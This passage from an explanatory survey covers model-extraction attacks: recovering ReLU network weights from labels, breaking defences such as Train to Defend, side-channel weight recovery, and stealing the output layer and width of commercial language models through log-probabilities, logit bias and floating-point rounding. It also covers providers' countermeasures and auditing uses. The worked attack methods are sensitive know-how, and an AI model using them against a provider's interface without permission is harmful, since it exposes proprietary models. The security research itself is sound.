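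The copy is wrong only on inputs where one of these neurons, or one treated as always inactive, changes state. If there are 20 such neurons and each changes state on at most one input in a million, the copy is correct on at least 99.998% of inputs. Their attack gives up strict equivalence to avoid an exponential search. The three researchers call both it and the original attack entirely theoretical, because both assume that the attacker can locate every bend without numerical error.

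### Complete attacks on small networks

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), by the same team, then dealt with the numerical errors and extracted trained networks using only labels. It replaced the walks along the decision boundary, which need a new, very precise measurement after every bend, with a calculation on data the attacker already has.

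In the example network, the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary changes at the bend at (1, 0), from (1, −1) on one side to (4, 5) on the other. The difference is (3, 6), which is three times the first neuron's weights (1, 2), because the neuron contributes to the logits only on its active side. This makes (4, 5) much closer to parallel with (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.98 compared with −0.32 for (1, −1). At other bends the neuron's contribution may have the opposite sign, so Ito and colleagues identify the active side as the one where the cosine varies more from bend to bend. The full method also corrects for deeper layers stretching some directions more than others. With 50 bends per neuron and accurate signatures, it found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five of an MNIST network with 128 neurons per layer.

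Ito and colleagues also had to reject false signatures. In deep layers, several bends can lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary, and the grouping test then wrongly classifies that piece as a neuron. They discard a candidate if it matches the decision boundary's measured orientation, and they check whether the boundary bends where it meets the candidate in other regions. For weights that no bend of the neuron can reveal, they use cross-layer extraction.

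The complete attack ran on four networks with 784 inputs and 16 neurons per hidden layer, which have about 14,000 parameters each.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs. It found no persistent neurons in these networks, so the experiment doesn't test how well the attack handles them. The agreement figures come from 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs. On real images the missing neurons may be active more often, which could lower the agreement.

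Finding bends took nearly all the queries. Grouping them also becomes slow in wider networks, because the original test compares every pair of bends using about 2d vectors, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, found that four vectors are enough. At each bend, the perpendicular directions of the two boundary pieces span a plane that contains the neuron's weight vector. If two bends belong to the same neuron, their planes share that vector, so the four directions span three dimensions instead of four. A faster version estimates the weight vector from each bend separately and checks whether the estimates are nearly parallel. For 2,000 bends, this reduced the grouping time from about 847 hours to about a minute.

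The speedup doesn't reduce the number of queries. Using labels alone, Chen and colleagues recovered the signatures of the first two layers of an MNIST network with 64 neurons per layer, and 26 of the 64 in the third. On a network with the same layout as the million-parameter CIFAR-10 classifier, they recovered the first layer and 238 of 256 signatures in the second, but still used the true weights to find the bends. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels alone in under 13 hours. Convolution helps because many neurons share the same weights, so the attacker can combine bends from different neurons.

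### Rounding outputs and changing the network

Services that need to return scores can round them, which hides the tiny output differences that the original attacks use to find critical points and measure slopes. An attacker can reduce the resulting error by taking wider steps between queries. If the interface rounds to four decimal places, the difference between two outputs can be wrong by up to 0.0001. The estimated slope can then be wrong by up to 100 over a step of one millionth, but by at most 0.001 over a step of 0.1. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja used wider steps in an adapted attack and recovered networks despite the rounding. However, wider steps are more likely to cross a second neuron's boundary and mix up the two neurons' weights.

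Another approach is to change the network itself. Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, insert small convolutional networks between the layers. These networks copy their input and add a little noise, which hardly changes the predictions but creates extra neuron boundaries that the attacker has to distinguish from the original ones. Without the noise, the new boundaries would lie far from the original ones or almost on top of them, and the attacker could ignore them. Chabanne and colleagues also suggest swapping the inserted networks between queries. This looks more promising than keeping them fixed, because all the attacks described so far assume that the function stays the same between queries.

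Kurian and Aysu (2025) called their method, Train to Defend, the first defence against these attacks, although the proposal by Chabanne and colleagues is five years older. They train chosen pairs of neurons to have similar weights by minimising

task loss + λ · Σ ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖²,

where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the weights of a pair and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that similar neurons switch together, so that the attacker measures a mixture of their weights at each kink. Protecting the first layer should be enough, since existing attacks need it to reach the others. In their tests, existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

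Wu and colleagues found that the attacks had failed for a different reason. Suppose one neuron has the sum x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and a similar one has x₁ + 2.1x₂ − 1.2. At (1, 0), the first sum is zero and the second is −0.2, so changing x₁ by 0.00001 in either direction can switch the first neuron but not the second. In six protected networks, no measurement with steps of up to about 0.00003 crossed two first-layer boundaries. With steps of 0.001, up to 3.4% did, so rounding the outputs and making neurons similar might work better together than separately, though Wu and colleagues did not test that combination.

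The failure came from how the original program grouped critical points. It assigns two signatures to the same neuron if enough of their weight ratios agree, and for 784 inputs, ten matches are enough. Similar neurons easily pass this test, and in four of the protected networks the program merged the entire first layer into one group. Wu and colleagues instead scale one signature by the single factor that best fits it to the other across all the weights, then require both the weights and the bias to match. This raised the share of first-layer signatures recovered from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with a relative error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷.

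They tested only the recovery of first-layer signatures from exact outputs, and did not extract a whole protected network. Recovering the signatures is still enough to undermine the defence, which depends on keeping them hidden.

### Physical leaks

Cameras, drones and cars increasingly run networks on their own chips, which leak information through side channels such as power use, electromagnetic emission and timing. An attacker who has the device can measure these. Batina and colleagues (2019) used such measurements to recover both the architecture and the weights of small networks, with an average weight error of 0.0025. Query attacks usually assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, which a side channel can reveal.

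Power analysis comes from codebreaking. A chip computes a neuron's sum one product at a time, and its power use depends partly on how many bits of the running total are 1 or how many change. For each guess at a weight, the attacker predicts the power use for many known inputs and compares the predictions with recordings, called traces. The correct guess should match best.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated this attack without measurement noise. Recovering a key of the standard cipher AES took fewer than ten traces, while exact recovery of even simple networks could take more than 150,000. One reason is that many networks use 16-bit arithmetic, in which representable numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If the running total is 8 and the next input is 1, weights of 0.001 and 0.003 both leave the total at 8 after rounding, so no recording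 of that step can distinguish them.

The other reason is that classifiers discard detail rather than scrambling data as ciphers do. Values in deeper layers therefore vary less from input to input, which gives the attacker less to compare. Using realistic images instead of random inputs increases the variation somewhat.

Copying a network's accuracy takes far fewer traces than recovering its exact weights, but the number still grows exponentially with depth. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 traces were enough for an eight-layer image classifier and 20,000 for the 11-layer VGG-11, but 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18, which Qaiss and colleagues count as having 21 layers. With realistic noise, recovering even the first layer took more than ten million traces. They note that earlier attacks recovered only a few weights, mostly from shallow layers, or assumed that the attacker already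 knew the preceding layers.

Coqueret and colleagues combine side-channel measurements with label-only queries to extract networks that are not fully connected. Their attacker needs access to the device as well as its answers, so the attack does not apply to a model that runs only on its owner's servers.

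## Recovering the last layer of commercial language models

The attacks on ReLU networks use real-valued inputs, which an attacker can change by a millionth at a time. A language model takes text as input, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), so such small changes aren't possible. Commercial language models also have far more weights, use smooth activations instead of ReLU, and contain components such as attention, which mixes information from different positions in the text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that avoids these obstacles by starting from the output end and recovering the last layer without knowledge of how the earlier layers work.

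For each prompt x, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, which determines how likely that token is to come next. The earlier layers turn the prompt into an internal vector g(x), and the last layer multiplies this vector by the output projection matrix W:

logits = W · g(x).

The number of entries in g(x) is the hidden dimension, h, also called the model's width. W has one row per token and h columns. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and h is 4,096. Every list of 32,000 logits is a linear combination of the same 4,096 columns of W, so the lists span at most 4,096 dimensions, however many prompts are used.

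### Finding the width and the matrix

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Three prompts produce the internal vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−2, 1). The attacker sees only the logits, which are in the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
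| D | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| E | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | −3 |

The third column of logits is the first minus the second, so it adds no new direction. Further prompts wouldn't add one either, so the attacker can conclude that h is 2.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so the match is never exact. Carlini and colleagues therefore use the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each a size, called its singular value. The toy logits have singular values of about 10.9, 3.9 and 0. Rounding errors turn the zero into a small positive number, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop between consecutive values. For five of six open models, this method gave the true width to within one. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because the other 11 dimensions are so weak that they disappear at the model's normal precision.

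The attacker can also use the same logits to recover W, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. The logit columns for prompts 1 and 2 form the matrix W · G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the internal vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker knows this product but not G. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, as it is for the hidden neurons of a ReLU network, because the earlier layers could transform the internal vector and W could reverse the transformation without changing the logits. To check their results on the open models, Carlini and colleagues used the true W to find the best-fitting G. The typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix.

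Normalisation can narrow the ambiguity. Most language models rescale the internal vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places it on a sphere. W stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who finds the ellipsoid's shape knows W up to a rotation or reflection. This roughly halves the number of unknowns in G. Carlini and colleagues described the idea but had no efficient algorithm for it. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) carried it out on a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64 and recovered W up to a rotation, to nearly machine precision.

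Scaling this up would take many more logit vectors. Each vector gives one equation for the ellipsoid, which has h(h + 1)/2 unknown coefficients. That is 2,080 coefficients for Khilar's toy model but about 8.4 million for LLaMA 7B. Finding the width of LLaMA 7B, by comparison, takes only slightly more than 4,096 logit vectors.

### Rebuilding logits from a restricted interface

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had a logit-bias option, which let users add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to ban a word. These two features were enough to reconstruct the full list of logits.

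A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term, which is the same for every token in a query. For prompt 1 in the toy model, token E has the highest logit, 4, and D has the lowest, −1. Adding a bias of 10 raises D's logit to 9 and brings D into the top results. Subtracting E's log-probability from D's cancels the normalising term and leaves 9 − 4 = 5. Subtracting the bias then gives −5, D's original logit relative to E's.

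With five log-probabilities per query, the attacker can compare four tokens with the reference token at once. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the width h needs to measure only slightly more than h tokens per prompt.

Removing the log-probabilities slows the attack but doesn't stop it. The attacker can adjust the biases until two tokens are almost tied, then use the biases to calculate the difference between their logits. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the interface returned five log-probabilities.

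### What the attack recovered

With OpenAI's permission, the team tested five models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
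| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team recovered the whole matrix only for Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in total. The paper's headline estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo matches the cost of recovering the instruct version's matrix. Recovering the chat version's would have cost about four times as much.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. In LLaMA 65B it has about 262 million, or 0.4%. An attacker can't run the model with W alone, because the layers that compute the internal vector are still secret.

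The attacker does learn the model's width, which hints at its total size. The singular values can also reveal which kind of normalisation the model uses, as they did for Ada and Babbage. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. They suggested that W might strengthen other attacks but did not test this.

### A leak for providers, a tool for auditors

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness at about the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs would make the model look wider. The guess is uncertain because babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two, and a width of 4,608,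 three times that of babbage-002, would fit the measurement without any corrupted outputs.

Finlayson and colleagues were mainly interested in checking up on providers. The space that a model's logits span works as a fingerprint, because two models are very unlikely to share it. In the toy model, for example, token C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, so a list of logits that breaks this rule must come from another model. They tested the idea on Pythia-70M, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. An output from one copy fitted that copy's space but not those of the copies saved just before and after it. An auditor needs the full list of output probabilities but not the prompt.

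An auditor who repeats the measurement over time can also detect changes that a provider hasn't announced.

| What changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor their space | No update |
| The logits but not their space | A new hidden prompt, or retraining that left W alone |
| The logits and their space | Retraining of the whole model |

A company that secretly resells an open model could avoid detection by retraining it slightly, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a model is original. Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should treat access to full outputs as a feature that builds trust, since knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor copy it. Auditors need the same outputs as attackers, so a provider that withholds them to block the attack also prevents audits.

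### What interfaces expose in 2026

To block the attack, Google and OpenAI limited queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, according to a blog post by Carlini and colleagues with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI made its change on 3 March 2024. According to a user in the developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, biases still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities it returned. This blocks the faster method but not the slower one, which uses only the chosen tokens. Anthropic's models were never vulnerable, because its interface had no logit-bias option.

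OpenAI's developer reference, *Create chat completion*, still lists both options in 2026, with log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens, but not every model supports them. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message that rules out log-probabilities for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Several GPT-5 models did return log-probabilities when reasoning was switched off. GPT-6 Astra probably doesn't return them, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists no setting that turns reasoning off.

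Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). According to a reply on Google's developer forum, the 3.X models no longer return them, and this is intentional (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

Even without biases, log-probabilities can reveal the number format a model uses. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identify this format from a single query. They search for a constant that, when added to all 20 log-probabilities, turns them into numbers the format can represent exactly. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit format and Gemini 2.0 uses a 32-bit one.

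### Leakage through rounding

Even an interface that returns only the chosen token can reveal more than the differences between logits. Softmax hides any constant added to every logit, and in exact arithmetic logit biases don't reveal it either. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recover this constant from floating-point rounding, which is coarser for larger numbers. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000019 apart just below 32 and twice as far apart just above it.

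Suppose two tokens have logits of either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and about 4.0000014 to the second's. In the first case, the sums are 32 and 32.0000014. The second sum rounds down to 32, and the first token is chosen if the system breaks ties in its favour. In the second case, the sums are 31.875 and 31.8750014. Floating-point numbers are more closely spaced below 32, so the second sum rounds up and the second token is chosen. The attacker can therefore tell the two cases apart from the chosen token, even though the original logits differ by 2 in both and so give identical probabilities.

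If the attacker knows the rounding rules and a suitable range for the logits, 52 queries are enough to recover a pair of original logits exactly. Chen and Gong tested recovery on 11 public models from seven families. They also extracted the whole 512 × 64 output matrix of a small model from its token choices, up to an unknown invertible matrix.

Earlier token-only attacks missed one part of W, a vector shared by all its rows, which changes every logit by the same amount. Recovering this vector makes the matrix more complete but does not improve the copy's predictions, because the vector has no effect on the probabilities. Providers can also easily prevent its recovery by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding biases. Both pairs in the example then become 0 and −2. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every difference the attack had relied on and did not change the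 model's token choices.

### Hiding the structure with noise

Providers can keep returning scores but add noise to them. Noise hides the weights more easily than the width. In Khilar's toy model, the error in W grew in proportion to the noise, but the singular values still gave the correct width at every noise level he tried.

Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, looked for noise that hides the width too. Several simple choices failed:

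- Fresh random noise on every query failed because an attacker can repeat a prompt about 40 times and average the answers.
- Noise sorted to match the order of the logits, which should preserve the model's preferences, had a low-dimensional structure of its own that revealed the width of Mistral-7B, an open model.
- Multiplying the logits by random factors badly damaged the output and still didn't hide the width.

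Boyle and colleagues' solution borrows from watermarking, which marks a model's text by slightly changing the odds of certain tokens. A function with a secret key computes the noise from the model's internal vector, so a repeated prompt gets the same noise and averaging the responses doesn't remove it. Before adding the noise, the method passes the logits through softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which preserves their order and makes the noise less likely to change it. They report that this version, with Gaussian noise, resisted all the attacks they considered while keeping output quality high. Stronger noise gives more protection but also changes the model's predictions more.

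A provider could also make the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the output matrix of GPT-2 Small and fed them random noise, which made the model's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

### How far inside a transformer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, because the nonlinear steps between layers destroy the simple structure it uses. Khilar argues that many of the deeper weights can't be recovered at all. In one toy model, the inputs to the second-to-last layer varied in only 8 of 64 directions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in that layer's first weight matrix had no effect on the output. A functionally equivalent copy wouldn't need to match the original weights, however. Khilar leaves open how far the result applies to realistic models.

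Two other studies in 2026 recovered inner parts of a transformer by giving the attacker much more access. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) study a single attention head, which compares each vector in a sequence with the last vector and outputs a weighted average. The attacker can submit any sequence of real-valued vectors and read the exact numerical output.

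If the input sequence is a single vector x, the attention head gives it all the attention and outputs v · x, where v is a secret vector. With d-dimensional inputs, d such queries reveal v. Suppose v is (2, 1) and the attacker submits the sequence (1, 1), (1, 0). Each vector alone would give 3 and 2 respectively, so an output of 2.731 means the head put 73.1% of its attention on the first. As in logistic regression, the log-odds, ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, give a linear equation in the head's secret weights. Another d² queries of this kind reveal all of them.

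The method extends to a one-layer transformer if the attacker can also learn its feed-forward part. However, commercial models accept only tokens, not arbitrary vectors, and they use many attention heads in parallel. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that different weights for several heads can compute exactly the same function.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attacked the feed-forward blocks that many current language models use. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth activation, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The activation has no kinks to find, so the attacker measures how the output curves. This gives the direction of the first sum's weights but not their sign.

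The attacker finds the sign by comparing the outputs for opposite inputs. Suppose a unit has one input and both its weights are 1. With the SiLU activation, it returns 3.52 at x = 2 and 0.48 at x = −2. If the first weight were −1, it would return −0.48 and −3.52. Half the difference between the two outputs is 1.52 in both cases, but half their sum changes from 2 to −2. The attacker can therefore use the differences to find the sizes of the weights and the sums to find their signs.

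The copies had a median output error below one part in 100,000 on blocks from six layers of a Qwen model run in high precision. With four lower-precision formats, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no copy reproduced every stored weight. The attacker must be able to feed chosen vectors directly into the block and read its output. Shi and Fu say nobody yet knows how to work out those internal outputs from a complete model's answers.

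An attacker who only wants to reproduce a model's behaviour may not need its inner weights. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports that a table of log-probabilities for many prompts and many longer continuations is also approximately low-dimensional, and that the last layer alone doesn't explain this. If the structure were exact, the language model would be equivalent to a much simpler one, in which each token multiplies a short hidden vector by a matrix that depends only on the token and its position. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds a learning method on this structure. A copy learned this way would model the original's output probabilities without revealing its weights.
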